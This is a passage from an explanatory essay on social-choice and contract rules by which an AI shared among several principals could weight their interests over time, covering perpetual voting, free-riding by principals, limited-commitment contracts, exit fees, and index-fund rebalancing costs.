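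Before the toss, each principal's best possible average is 15, so the rule divides both principals' payoffs by the same number. It then gives 20 to whoever wins the toss, so each can expect 10. If the AI recalculates this scale after the toss, the loser gains 6 and the winner loses 8. The principals can prevent this by fixing the scale at the start, but it may fit badly when the AI later finds options that nobody foresaw.

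## Weights that rise for principals who have been losing

Five friends have dinner together every week. Three always want French food and two always want Indian. If they vote each week, they eat French food every time, although a fair arrangement would serve Indian food at 40 percent of the dinners. Lackner (2020), in *Perpetual Voting*, uses this example to argue that a group which decides repeatedly should take account of who won before. A shared AI with fixed equal weights has the same defect. If a dinner is worth 1 to a friend who likes it and 0 to one who doesn't, French food scores 3 and Indian food 2 every week.

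One remedy is to lower a principal's weight each time its reported choice wins. Let the weight be 1/(1 + 2k), where k is the number of past rounds that choice has won. French food wins the first dinner by 3 to 2. The three winners then have weight 1/3 each, so Indian food wins the second by 2 to 1. The next three dinners are French, Indian and French, for a total of three French and two Indian.

Like the weights in Critch and Russell's rule, these weights follow a formula fixed at the start. But they depend on the preferences the principals report, and principals can misreport their preferences when it benefits them.

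### Perpetual Consensus

Lackner compares eight rules of this general kind and recommends two. One of them, Perpetual Consensus, works as follows for n principals:

1. Every principal starts with a weight of 1.
2. In each round, the principals name the options they approve of. The AI adds up the weights of each option's supporters, ignoring anyone whose weight is zero or less, and picks the option with the highest total.
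3. The supporters whose weights counted towards the winner pay n between them, in equal shares.
4. Every principal's weight rises by 1.

After the first dinner, everyone's weight rises from 1 to 2, and the three French-food lovers then lose 5/3 each, which leaves them at 1/3. The dinners again run French, Indian, French, Indian, French, after which everyone is back at 1. In a sequel with the same title, Lackner and Maly (2021) report a connection between this rule and Frege's method of allotting parliamentary seats.

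Lackner tests the rules for three properties. The first is proportionality in simple cases. If n principals face the same choice n times and each approves of one option, an option with three supporters should win three times. The second is that a unanimous decision should have no effect on later ones. The third is a limit on how many rounds in a row a principal can lose.

| Rule | Weight after a win | Weight after a loss | Proportional in simple cases | Ignores unanimous decisions | Limits losing streaks |
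|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual PAV | 1/(k + 1) | Unchanged | Yes | No | No |
| Perpetual Unit-Cost | Unchanged | Rises by 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Perpetual Reset | Back to 1 | Rises by 1 | No | No | Yes |
| Perpetual Consensus | Rises by 1, minus a share of n | Rises by 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under Perpetual Consensus, no principal can lose (n² + 3n)/4 rounds in a row, which is 10 rounds for the five friends. The other rule Lackner recommends, Perpetual Quota, compares each principal's wins with the number its level of support would justify. It did best in most of his simulations but puts no limit on losing streaks.

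The 1/(1 + 2k) rule doesn't either. Suppose A alternates between siding with B and siding with C for 20 rounds, so that A wins all 20 while B and C win 10 each. If A then starts disagreeing with both, it loses the next 31 rounds.

The second property matters because whoever writes the agenda could otherwise add questions to change the weights. Suppose B and C have beaten A in round 1 under the 1/(1 + 2k) rule, so that A would win round 2 by 1 to 2/3. If B first calls a vote on a question that everyone answers the same way, A's weight drops to 1/3 and the others' to 1/5 each, so A loses by 1/3 to 2/5. Under Perpetual Consensus, the unanimous decision would subtract 1 from everyone's weight and add 1 back, leaving the weights unchanged.

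But this protection seems to lapse when somebody's weight isn't positive. After the fourth dinner, the Indian-food lovers have a weight of 0 and the others have 5/3. By Lackner's formula, a unanimous vote then subtracts weight only from the French-food lovers and returns everyone to 1. The next two disputed dinners would be French and Indian instead of French twice, so the Indian-food lovers have a reason to call the vote.

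### Reopening the same decision

These rules suit a series of separate decisions. If the AI applies them month after month to a single decision, it loses resources by reversing that decision, much as it did when the weights swung back and forth.

Suppose A wants one warehouse and B and C want another, and the AI chooses again each month by the 1/(1 + 2k) rule. A wins in months 2, 5 and 8. A month in the preferred warehouse is worth 3 to a principal, and each move costs each principal 1. Over nine months the AI moves six times, so A ends with 3 and B and C with 12 each. If the AI had given A the last three months together, it would have moved once, and each principal would have ended with 5 more. Whoever handles the moves gets regular business under this rule without having to trick the AI or guess when the weights will change.

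### Counting benefits instead of wins

In *Fair and Efficient Social Choice in Dynamic Settings*, Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer have each principal report a number for every option, which shows how much the principal cares in a way that a vote doesn't. They study the Proportional Fair rule, which network engineers already used. It sets a principal's weight to 1 divided by the total benefit the principal has received so far.

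Suppose principal 1 has received 1 and principal 2 has received 3. One option gives them 2 and 3, and another gives them 3 and 1. The weights are 1 and 1/3, so the first option scores 2 + 1 = 3 and the second scores 3 + 1/3. The AI picks the second, which favours the principal who is behind.

The Nash bargaining solution also weights principals inversely to their gains, but applying it separately in each round can leave every principal worse off. Freeman and colleagues give an example in which two principals repeatedly choose between a gain of 3 for the first alone, 3 for the second alone, and 1 for each. The last option has the highest product of gains, so it is chosen every time and each principal gets 1 per round. If they took turns getting 3, each would average 1.5. Proportional Fair has them take turns because its weights carry over from one round to the next.

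Freeman and colleagues tested the rule on twelve computer applications that competed for two extra units of power over 497 rounds. It achieved about 80 percent of the highest product of benefits possible with full knowledge of the future. Benefits couldn't be misreported, because the researchers measured how many tasks each application completed.

Lying is also not a problem when the weights are assigned to goals instead of principals. A university department might want its new staff to be good at research, teaching and service, and raise the priority of whichever it has lately neglected. *Dynamic fairness-aware recommendation through multi-agent social choice* (Aird, Farastu and colleagues, 2023) applies social choice to recommender systems, on the grounds that fairness there has many aspects. If each aspect is a goal that the operator has written down, nobody has a motive to misreport it,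 whereas the principals of a shared AI do have a motive to misreport what they want.

### Opposing what will win anyway

In an invented example, A, B and C use the 1/(1 + 2k) rule. All three like option X in round 1, but A disagrees with the other two from round 2 onward.

If everyone is honest, X wins and all three weights fall to 1/3. A then loses round 2 by 1/3 to 2/3. If A instead claims in round 1 to prefer Y, X still wins by 2 to 1. The weights of B and C fall to 1/3, while A keeps its weight of 1 because its reported choice lost. A then wins round 2 by 1 to 2/3, so it gets its preferred outcome in both rounds.

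Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, call this free-riding and define it as "untruthfully opposing a necessarily winning candidate". Free-riding also works when weights depend on losses instead of wins, as in the rules that *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) describes. If each loss adds 1 to a principal's weight, A's lie raises A's weight to 2, so A ties round 2 instead of losing it 1 to 2. Proportional Fair has the same weakness. Suppose A and B have each received 10, and a project they both want then gives each of them 10 more. If A reports that it gained nothing from the project, A's weight stays at 1/10 while B's falls to 1/20. An option worth 6 to A then beats one worth 10 to B, by 0.6 to 0.5.

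A wins rounds 2, 5 and 8 if it lies, and rounds 4, 7 and 10 if it is honest. Lying therefore never puts A more than one win ahead, and the totals are equal after rounds 4, 7 and 10. Lying also moves each win two rounds earlier, which can hurt A. If the one decision A cares about comes up in round 4, A would have won it by being honest.

The lie can also backfire immediately. If A and B both report Y in round 1, Y wins by 2 to 1 although nobody likes it. This counts as a win for A and B, so their weights fall to 1/3 each, while C keeps its weight of 1. In round 2, A loses to B and C by 1/3 to 4/3.

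### What is proved

Lackner and colleagues study two large families of rules. In the first, named after the mathematician Thorvald Thiele, each further win for a principal adds no more to the score than the one before. The 1/(1 + 2k) rule belongs to this family because its wins count 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on. In the second, the AI ranks principals from least to most satisfied and weights them by rank. Each family has a version that decides all issues at once and one that decides them in order.

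They prove that principals can benefit from free-riding under all of these rules except the utilitarian one, which gives everybody the same weight forever and results in French food every week. The utilitarian rule is safe because it decides each issue separately, so a lie about one can't affect another.

It is less clear whether any fair rule outside these families escapes the problem. Freeman and colleagues think there "appears to be no hope" in the most general setting, because an AI can't tell a principal who under-reports a benefit from one who really is unhappy. This is a judgment, and they expect that restricting what principals can report might help. *Online Temporal Voting* (2026) reports a proof that a deterministic rule that maximizes the satisfaction of the least satisfied voter fails even a relaxed requirement of honesty. The broader claim that proportional rules always reward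 some lie is still a conjecture. *Not in My Backyard! Temporal Voting Over Public Chores* (2025) leaves open a similar question about decisions that aim to keep the largest individual burden small.

Free-riding is riskier under some rules than others. It can never hurt the liar under the leximin rule, which considers all issues together and makes the least satisfied principal as satisfied as possible, then the next least, and so on. It can often hurt the liar if the AI decides the issues one at a time. Lackner and colleagues give an example with five voters and five issues, in which the AI always tries to raise the lowest satisfaction. If voter 1 votes honestly, it gets three of the five decisions it wants. If it lies about the second issue, it wins the third, which it would otherwise have lost, but then loses the fourth and fifth and ends up with two.

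A principal may also find it hard to tell whether lying will help. For rules that settle all issues at once, even determining whether a given option wins is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. For rules that take issues in order, a principal can easily check whether it can oppose an option without defeating it. But deciding whether this helps in the long run is NP-complete for many of these rules, including the 1/(1 + 2k) rule.

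This is a weak defence in practice for a shared AI with a handful of principals. If A expects ten rounds in which it could free-ride, it has 1,024 combinations to try, which a computer can do almost instantly. Lackner and colleagues warn that modern solvers can handle many hard problems, though they add that a voter with such tools has no reason to stop at free-riding. A stronger obstacle is that A would need to know everyone's preferences on all the later issues.

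Lackner and colleagues also simulated 1,000 elections with 20 voters, 20 issues and four candidates per issue. They counted only lies about a single issue that changed how many decisions the liar truly liked. Such a lie hurt the liar on average 3.7 percent of the time under a sequential rule equivalent to Perpetual PAV, and 17.2 percent of the time under sequential leximin. They call this risk considerable, but it looks small from the liar's side, since at 3.7 percent about 26 lies help for every one that hurts. The simulations also show that rules closer to equal fixed weights give fewer voters a chance to free-ride. Having more voters would reduce the chances too, because each would decide fewer outcomes, but a shared AI may have only two or three principals.

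With so few principals, however, the others may notice. If A has asked for X for years and suddenly opposes it, B and C will probably guess why.

### Saving up for the decision that matters

The principals can do more harm if they know which decisions are coming. Suppose A disagrees with B and C from the first round, so under the 1/(1 + 2k) rule A loses round 1 and is due to win round 2. Each decision is worth 1 to whoever wins it, except the one in round 3, which is about a five-year lease worth 10 to A.

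If A takes its turn in round 2, it loses the lease by 1/3 to 2/3. If it sits out round 2, B and C win again and their weights fall to 1/5 each. A keeps its weight of 1 and wins the lease by 1 to 2/5, so it gives up 1 in round 2 to get 10 from the lease.

This needn't be a bad thing. If the lease is worth only 1 each to B and C, they have swapped one ordinary decision for another, and A is 9 better off. But if the lease is worth 10 to each of them too, A has gained 9 and they have lost 9 each. B and C would then have reason to sit out some trivial rounds themselves, and the AI would have to make those decisions without knowing what anyone wanted.

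Free-riding is a cheaper way to save up. When A sits out a disputed round it gives up something, but when it opposes a trivial decision that everyone likes, it gives up nothing. A principal who can put items on the agenda could arrange for a few of these to come up just before the lease. (The order of issues also matters when principals bargain, but there it changes the fallback for the next round of talks.)

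Lackner says that a rule shouldn't give absent voters an unfair advantage. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) considers software that votes in their place. If a delegate voted for A in round 2 and the AI counted the win as A's, A would gain nothing by staying away. But a delegate that learned A's preferences from A's past votes would also learn from any dishonest ones. The same problem arises with strategic feedback to language models.

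### Possible remedies

The AI could keep the order of issues secret. In the free-riding example, this would remove most of A's gain from lying, but not all of it. If A knows that the important decision is coming in round 2, lying in round 1 turns a certain loss into a certain win. If the decision is equally likely to come up in any of rounds 2 to 9, and A doesn't know which, lying raises its chance of winning from 2/8 to 3/8. Secrecy is also hard to arrange, because everyone knows when leases and budgets fall due, and whoever sets the secret order can favour a friend.

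Weighting by stakes is a better defense against lies about trivial decisions. Suppose k rises by the importance of each decision a principal wins, and round 1 has an importance of 0.1. After A's lie, B and C still have weights of 0.83 each, so A loses round 2 by 1 to 1.67. A would have to oppose six such decisions in a row before it could win, and B and C would surely notice. But A can still free-ride on a major decision that everyone supports. The AI also needs to know the stakes. If it asks the principals, each will understate the importance of the decisions it expects to win. The money involved is a more objective measure, but the same sum may matter much more to one company than to another.

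Lackner suggests a similar compromise, in which the AI decides in favour of those who find an issue critical and gives higher priority later to those who yielded. This suits honest principals very well, but a dishonest one will claim that many issues are critical.

A fixed budget of votes removes the reward for pretending to lose. Under the economist Alessandra Casella's storable votes, people can save votes from one decision and spend them on another. Their remaining votes depend on how many they have spent, not on whether they won. Saving votes is allowed and visible, but it takes skill. Lackner objects that minorities have to store and spend votes strategically to get their fair share, and he wants rules that provide it without strategy.

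A budget also brings back an older form of free-riding. Suppose three principals have 3 votes each to spend across three disputed decisions. A puts all 3 on the lease, while B and C each put 1 on every decision, so A wins the lease by 3 to 2. To outvote A, B and C need 4 votes on the lease between them, and each would prefer the other to supply the extra two.

Finally, the AI could judge satisfaction by outcomes instead of by the principals' reports, as Freeman and colleagues did when they counted completed tasks. If company A claims not to want the warehouse but then fills it with goods, the AI can lower A's weight to 1/3, as it would have if A had been honest. To keep its weight of 1, A would have to leave the warehouse empty. A loses a lot by doing this when the decision is important but little when it is trivial, so it could still waste a few small benefits before a big decision. Those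 benefits would be lost, with no gain to B or C.

Measuring benefits and weighting by stakes each fix a weakness in the other here. If k rises by the size of the benefit the AI measures, wasting a benefit of 0.1 leaves A only 0.1 behind the others, which isn't enough to win round 2. A can still build up weight for later rounds, but only by giving up real benefits in proportion. Measuring benefits is feasible for warehouses and computing power, where the AI can count pallets or tasks. It is much harder for a family or a group of states, whose members may care most about things the AI can learn about only from their own reports.

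## Weights that change only when a principal would otherwise leave

A principal that keeps losing can leave as well as vote strategically. A contract can allow the weights to change only when a principal's outside option, meaning what it would get by leaving, is better than staying. That principal's weight then rises by the least amount that keeps it in. Economists call such arrangements contracts with limited commitment, because the parties agree on a plan but remain free to walk away.

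Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, worked out the rule for a firm and a worker who dislikes risk. Either can break the contract at no cost and hire or work at the going wage, which varies randomly. In the best contract that neither would ever break, each going wage has an interval of acceptable contract wages around it. The contract wage stays the same while it is inside the current interval, and otherwise moves to the nearest edge.

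### Ten units a period

In a hypothetical example, a shared AI produces ten units a year for two principals, A and B. Each principal's utility is the logarithm of the units it gets, so the AI divides the units in proportion to the weights. With weights of 0.5 each, both get 5. Either principal can leave permanently, and expects to get its current outside option every year if it does.

The table compares two rules. The first changes the weights only as much as needed to prevent an exit. The second adjusts them every year to track power, giving each principal its outside option plus half of whatever remains.

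| Year | A's outside option | B's outside option | Smallest change (A–B) | Tracking power (A–B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 5–5 | 5–5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 6–4 | 6.5–3.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6–4 | 5–5 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 6–4 | 6.5–3.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 5–5 | 4–6 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 5–5 | 5–5 |

In year 2, A could get 6 elsewhere, so the AI raises A's share to 6. A's outside option falls in year 3, but A keeps the 6. B would prefer the old split, but its only alternative is to leave and get 3 instead of 4. The split changes again only in year 5, when B's outside option exceeds 4.

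The smallest-change rule changes the split twice, and the tracking rule changes it five times. If the AI were myopic and also held one of the two projects from the earlier money pump, and neither project paid out until the end, an outsider could charge it up to 8 for swaps under the tracking rule and up to 2 under the smallest-change rule.

### Why the higher share lasts

Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues (2023), in *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply*, write the rule for married couples as

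μ_t = μ_(t−1) + ν_t

where μ_t is a spouse's weight in period t. The increase ν_t is zero unless that spouse would otherwise leave, in which case it is just large enough to make staying equally attractive. In year 2 of the example, A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while B's stays at 0.5. Rescaled to add up to one, these are 0.6 and 0.4.

B also benefits from letting A keep the increase after A's option has fallen. Suppose only two years remain, future years count fully, and A could get 6 in each by leaving. With logarithmic utility, a principal is indifferent between two streams if their yearly amounts have the same product. The AI can keep A by giving it 6 and 6, or 7.2 and then 5, because both multiply to 36. That leaves B with 4 and 4 in the first case and 2.8 and 5 in the second. These multiply to 16 and 14, so B prefers the first case, where A keeps its increase.

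However, A accepts less in the first year only because the AI promises A more than 5 in the second. If the AI went back to equal weights in the second year, it would choose 5–5 and break the promise. A would foresee this and demand 7.2 in the first year. This is the time inconsistency that Strotz found in his consumer.

*Recursive Contracts* (2019), by the economists Marcet and Marimon, offers a way to plan around it. The planner adds one number per party to its description of the current situation. These numbers record the increases that earlier promises required, and the planner uses them as the weights for the rest of the plan. When the AI plans again in the second year, it starts from weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and finds that 6–4 is best, as it promised.

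An AI that follows its plan has no reason to pay an outsider to make a swap and then reverse it, just as under the rules fixed at the start. Refusing both trades also does not make either principal more likely to leave.

The example depends on the logarithm. If each unit were worth the same to a principal however many it already had, the AI would give A all ten units at weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and equal weights would again produce a tie. *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets* (Cole and Kubler, 2011) shows that Marcet and Marimon's method fails in such cases, and repairs it by having the planner also track the result of a lottery. A shared AI could more simply store the amounts it has promised.

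The rule is still only second best. If A and B don't know whose option will rise first, both would rather start with an unbreakable promise to split the units equally, because they prefer a sure 5 to an even chance of 6 or 4.

### Patience and larger groups

Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, apply the rule to households that help each other through bad years. In one of their numerical examples, each of two households has a 10 percent chance of losing half its income in any period. How much they can help each other depends on the discount factor:

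- Above 0.965, the weights eventually stop changing and the households share all their risk.
- Between 0.855 and 0.965, they share some of it, and the weights keep moving.
- Below 0.855, no arrangement survives, because a household with a good harvest cares too little about future help to give any away.

Kocherlakota (1996) reaches a similar general conclusion in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*. If the parties are patient enough, incomplete sharing is never best in the long run.

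Once a principal reaches the point of leaving, the earlier history stops mattering. After year 5 in the example, the AI treats A and B just as it would have if A had never received 6. Principals also can't fade away as they could under the fixed rule for patience, because no principal's share can fall below what that principal would get by leaving. Ligon and colleagues point out that the same rule describes two political parties that take turns in power, where a party's share reflects both its current strength and its past support.

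With more than two principals, those who aren't about to leave all give up part of their shares to keep one who is. Suppose A, B and C get 5, 3 and 2, and C could now get 3.6 by leaving. For the kind of utility function that Ligon and colleagues assume, which includes the logarithm, A and B must give up the same percentage, which leaves them with 4 and 2.4.

Several principals may also leave together. Bold's *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing* argues that it is inconsistent to assume that a whole group can coordinate but a part of it can't. When parts can coordinate, what a principal on the verge of leaving gets depends partly on the current incomes of others who are also on the verge of leaving. If A and B could get 7 by leaving together, the 6.4 they have between them wouldn't be enough to keep them. But C needs 3.6 of the ten units, so no split would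 keep all three.

### Evidence from villages

Ligon and colleagues tested the rule on three villages in southern India, using six years of records from 34, 36 and 36 households. Farm incomes there vary a lot, and neighbours help each other with gifts and informal loans that no court enforces. The researchers took each household's starting weight from its spending on food and clothing in the first year. They then predicted its later spending from incomes under four models and compared the predictions with its actual spending. The table gives the correlations.

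| Model | Aurepalle | Shirapur | Kanzara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each household lives on its own income | 0.659 | 0.491 | 0.592 |
| Weights never change | 0.600 | 0.574 | 0.685 |
| Weights return to their starting values whenever possible | 0.731 | 0.590 | 0.745 |
| Weights stay where the last change left them | 0.734 | 0.616 | 0.756 |

The last model, the smallest-change rule, does best in every village, but its lead over the third model is small and it has an extra parameter to fit. The results support the idea that the risk of exit limits sharing, and they give weaker support to the idea that increases persist.

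The model also doesn't match both the levels of consumption and its changes with the same parameters. When a household's share of village income changed, its share of consumption changed by about 28 percent as much in Aurepalle, 12 percent in Shirapur and 13 percent in Kanzara. With parameters fitted to levels of consumption, as in the table, the model predicts almost no response. With parameters fitted to changes, it predicts about 12.5, 12.5 and 13 percent, which is close in Shirapur and Kanzara but less than half the observed figure in Aurepalle, and it predicts far more inequality than the villages had.

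Ligon and colleagues suggest that savings, which they left out, may explain part of the failure. That seems plausible, because recorded village incomes were between 1.2 and 2.9 times consumption. They also cite Foster and Rosenzweig, who used data from India and Pakistan to test whether current transfers depend on past ones. Foster and Rosenzweig found that limited commitment substantially constrained transfers, and that altruism made them easier to sustain.

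### Evidence from couples

Married couples are a closer comparison to a shared AI's principals, since spouses make joint decisions for years and either can leave. In *Household Intertemporal Behaviour*, Mazzocco (2007) used the US Consumer Expenditure Survey to test whether households behave as if their members had fixed the weights permanently. If they had, later news that favours one spouse wouldn't change how the couple divides its consumption. Mazzocco strongly rejected the hypothesis of fixed weights.

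This result doesn't show which kind of revision couples use, because spouses who bargained afresh every month would also fail the test. Theloudis and colleagues separate the possibilities by looking at past wages as well as current ones:

- If a couple's weights are fixed, neither a recent pay rise nor an old one affects them.
- If the couple bargains afresh each period, only current wages matter.
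- Under limited commitment, an old pay rise can still matter, because it may have led to a revision that remains in force.

They measure the effect by hours of work, since a spouse whose weight rises should take more leisure while the other works more. Their data are 13,955 observations of working couples between 1999 and 2019 from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey. They reject both fixed weights and fresh bargaining. Pay rises, including those from several periods earlier, reduced the recipient's own hours and increased the partner's, as limited commitment predicts.

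Couples differed widely around these averages, and many behaved as if their weights were fixed. Limited commitment allows current and past wages to matter in every equation, so no conventional statistical test could have rejected it here. The evidence for it is that the effects have the predicted signs. The sample also excludes couples who separated before completing three survey rounds, for whom the rule failed most clearly.

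Some apparent revisions may have a simpler explanation. *Consume now or later?*, a study of household spending cited by Millner and Heal, fits the choices of 98.4 percent of its sample just by letting household members differ a little in patience. The panel is short, though, so fitting nearly everyone may not have been very hard. In the labour market, a survey by Thomas and Worrall reports considerable support for contracts that only one side is free to leave.

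### Buying a threat

In the ten-unit example, A's option rose by luck, but A could also have paid to raise it. Suppose both options are worth 3 and the split is 5–5. A pays a rival operator to make a binding offer, open for one week, to serve A alone and provide 6 units a year permanently. The shared AI has to match the offer, and A continues to receive 6 after the offer lapses.

If next year's units count for 0.9 of this year's, one more unit in this and every later year is worth

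1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

units today. (This assumes that A can borrow and save at a matching rate of interest.) So A would pay up to 10 for an offer that it never takes up. B loses as much as A gains before costs, and whatever A pays for the offer is waste.

B can respond in the same way. An offer worth 5 a year would restore the equal split, so B would also pay up to 10 to get one. If A didn't expect this, both have paid for threats and are back where they started. If it did, it would have done better to accept its own offer and end the shared arrangement.

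The tracking rule encourages even more spending on lasting threats. If A's option rises permanently from 3 to 4, tracking gives A half a unit more each year, worth 5 in total, while the smallest-change rule gives it nothing. A rise from 3 to 6 is worth 15 under tracking and 10 under the other rule. Tracking also fails to stop A from leaving for the one-week offer, because the split would return to 5–5 as soon as the offer lapsed. The principals would then get 6 and 3 instead of sharing 10.

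Theloudis and colleagues note a less obvious form of the same behaviour, in which couples may save too much because savings improve their position after a divorce. A company that shares an AI might similarly keep a half-built system of its own, or underused engineers, to improve its position if it left.

### Exit costs

A fee for leaving makes threats to leave less valuable. At a discount factor of 0.9, the rival's offer of 6 a year is worth 60 and A's existing share is worth 50. A fee of 10 cancels the difference, so the offer no longer gives A any leverage. A would need an offer of 7 a year to gain one more unit a year.

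Ligon and colleagues prove that if the penalties are high enough, the parties can share risk fully however impatient they are. Penalties also stop an arrangement with an end date from unravelling. Without them, promises that depend only on future gains fail in the last period, when there are none left to lose, and therefore in the period before, and so on back to the start.

The size of the penalties in practice is unclear. In the villages, the version of the model fitted to consumption levels implies that the penalty for breaking the arrangement was equivalent to a household losing 12, 16 and 21 percent of its consumption in every period. The version fitted to changes in consumption implies almost no penalty.

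A fee can trap a principal who has good reason to leave. With a fee of 10 and an outside option of 3, A would stay even if the others cut its share to 2. Theloudis and colleagues make the same point about marriage, where the freedom to leave protects spouses from economic abuse and lets them end a bad match.

A fee may also be hard to collect from a principal who has already left, so a deposit is safer. Ligon and colleagues find that shared investments can work like a deposit. A would lose a machine that stays with B, but being able to take the machine along would strengthen A's threat to leave. Such assets are therefore often best held by the members least likely to leave.

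### Checking the threats

The AI could wait to raise a weight until an independent auditor has confirmed the outside offer. This stops A from getting 6 with a forged letter, which would cost much less than a real offer, but A can still buy a real one. If the AI refuses to match a real offer because A paid for it, A will accept it, and B will be left with 3 instead of 4.

The AI could instead act before A spends anything. Suppose a binding offer of 6 a year costs 8. Buying the offer would be worth 60 − 8 = 52 to A, the same as receiving 5.2 a year without it. If the AI raises A's share to 5.2 first, A has nothing to gain from the purchase. B keeps 4.8 a year instead of 4, and nobody wastes the 8.

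This requires the AI to know how much a threat would cost. A has an incentive to understate the price, since claiming a price of 2 would entitle it to 5.8. An auditor could probably catch the larger lies by asking other operators for quotes, at least where several offer a similar service.

### Payments that leave nothing to reopen

The mathematician Leon Petrosyan instead uses a payment scheme, which he calls an imputation distribution procedure, that keeps each party's agreed total but sets when it is paid. Petrosyan (2015), in *Time-consistency*, calls the agreement time consistent if, at each moment as the parties carry out their plan, what each party is still owed matches what the agreed bargaining rule would award it in the smaller game that remains.

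In an invented example, principals A and B share ten units a year for three years, without discounting. Their bargaining rule gives each principal its outside option plus half of the remainder. Everyone knows in advance how the outside options will change. Except in the last column, the table's amounts are totals from the start of the given year to the end of the contract.

| Year | Units to come | Outside options (A, B) | Rule awards (A, B) | Paid this year (A, B) |
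|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 12, 6 | 18, 12 | 8, 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 4, 4 | 10, 10 | 4, 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 2, 0 | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |

Each year's payment is the award at the start of that year minus the award at the start of the next. If the AI instead paid A 6 and B 4 every year, the totals would be the same. But at the start of year 2, A would still be owed 12 and B 8. Bargaining again would give them 10 each, so B would ask to renegotiate. With the payments in the table, neither can gain from new talks, so neither has a reason to try to influence when they happen.

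The method also works with other bargaining rules. *Conditions for sustainable cooperation* (2015) adds two conditions for a lasting agreement. Strategic stability means that no party gains by departing from the agreement on its own. Proofness against irrational behaviour means that each party does at least as well as it would have done alone from the start, even if someone breaks up the arrangement for no good reason. The example meets the second condition. If the arrangement collapses after the first year, A has received 8 and can get 4 elsewhere, for a total of 12, while B has received 2 and can get 4, for a total of 6. These totals equal what they could have had without an agreement.

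The schedule covers only the changes the principals foresaw. If A unexpectedly buys an offer in year 2 that is worth 14 over the remaining two years, the 10 it is owed won't keep it from leaving. The AI would then need the smallest-change rule as well, and A would again have a reason to buy threats. The schedule also needs something the AI can give out in any year. Companies can use money for this, but a family that shares a household robot may have nothing similar.

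## Funds and trading pools that change their weights in public

With Petrosyan's payments, the principals have no reason to reopen their agreement, so they can safely show each other the schedule. But if the schedule is published, outsiders can also learn what the AI will want to buy or sell, and when. The best measurements of what this costs come from finance, where index funds and some automated trading pools change their weights publicly and traders can profit from the changes.

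### Buying before the funds do

An index is a published list of stocks with a weight for each. An index fund promises its investors the return of the index, so it holds the same stocks in the same proportions. The company that runs the index usually announces changes some days before they take effect. Most funds wait and trade at the closing price on the day of the change, because this keeps their returns closest to the index. In the meantime, anyone else can buy the stocks the funds will need, then sell them to the funds at a higher price.

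*The Hidden Costs of Indexing* (Lee, 2011) gives the example of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company. On 26 January 2010, Standard & Poor's announced that the company would join the S&P 500, its index of large American companies. Funds with over a trillion dollars followed that index and were due to buy the stock on 12 February. Within days the stock rose from $68 to about $76, although the business had not changed.

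Each fund loses little, because a newly added stock is a small part of what it owns. If the stock makes up 0.2 percent of the fund, and the fund pays 10 percent too much for it, the fund loses about two cents for every $100 it manages. A fund can also overpay when a stock is already in the index and only its weight changes. Dimensional's *Another Hidden Cost for Index Funds* describes managers having to buy more Tesla shares at a raised price after such a change.

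### What investors lose

In *The Disappearing Index Effect*, Greenwood and Sammon (2025) measured how far stock prices moved when companies joined or left the S&P 500 between 1980 and 2020. They subtracted the index's return from each stock's return to exclude general market movements.

| Period | Companies joining | Companies leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | +3.4% | −4.6% |
| 1990s | +7.4% | −16.1% |
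| 2000s | +5.2% | −12.4% |
| 2010s | Below +1% | −0.6% |

The effect first grew with the amount of money in index funds, then nearly vanished while that amount kept growing. The funds bought almost none of a new company's shares in the early 1990s and now buy over 6 percent.

Part of the explanation is that over 70 percent of additions now come from an index of medium-sized companies, whose funds must sell the stock just as S&P 500 funds buy it. In the 2010s, shares in companies that moved between the two indices fell by 1.8 percent on average, while shares in companies that joined directly still rose by 5.4 percent. Greenwood and Sammon find only mixed evidence that traders now buy before the announcement. The biggest change is that a purchase of a given size moves the price about a twentieth as much as it once did. Banks have set up specialist trading desks for index changes, and other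 large investors stand ready to sell to the funds.

Index funds still seem to pay for being predictable. Li's *Should Passive Investors Actively Manage Their Trades?* uses the daily holdings of exchange-traded funds, which investors can buy and sell like stocks. Of these funds, 56 percent track indices that announce changes in advance, and do all their trading at the closing price on the day of the change. This costs them 0.67 percent of the amount traded, three times what other institutions pay for trades of similar size. Any large trade moves the price a little, so only the excess can come from the way these funds trade.

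Gordon reports in *ETF industry hits back at claim index rebalances kill returns* that Li estimates the average yearly loss at 0.146 percent of a fund's assets. Together, the two figures suggest that a fund replaces about a fifth of its holdings this way each year. People in the industry told Gordon that Li had overlooked the ways managers can keep these costs down.

Dimensional, a fund manager that competes with index funds, puts the cost to investors in S&P 500 funds much lower, at $226 million a year, according to *Investor Alert*. That is about 0.02 percent of a trillion dollars.

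The clearest sign that funds' trades move prices is that the prices later reverse, since a rise caused by good news should last. Swedroe, in *The Hidden Costs of Index Replication*, reports that between 2019 and 2023, stocks added to an index rose by 0.09 percent relative to others in roughly the last ten seconds before the close on the day of the change, and had fallen by 0.13 percent by the next morning.

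Sammon and Shim (2026) separate changes in a fund's proportions from changes in its size. According to Alpha Architect, a site that summarizes financial research, a portfolio that copied the funds' additions and deletions lost 5.5 percent a year, though the loss was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for ordinary investment risks. A portfolio that copied how funds scale all their holdings when investors add or withdraw money had no measurable loss. For a shared AI, this suggests that changing its budget gives outsiders much less opportunity to exploit it than changing its weights.

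### The Goldman roll

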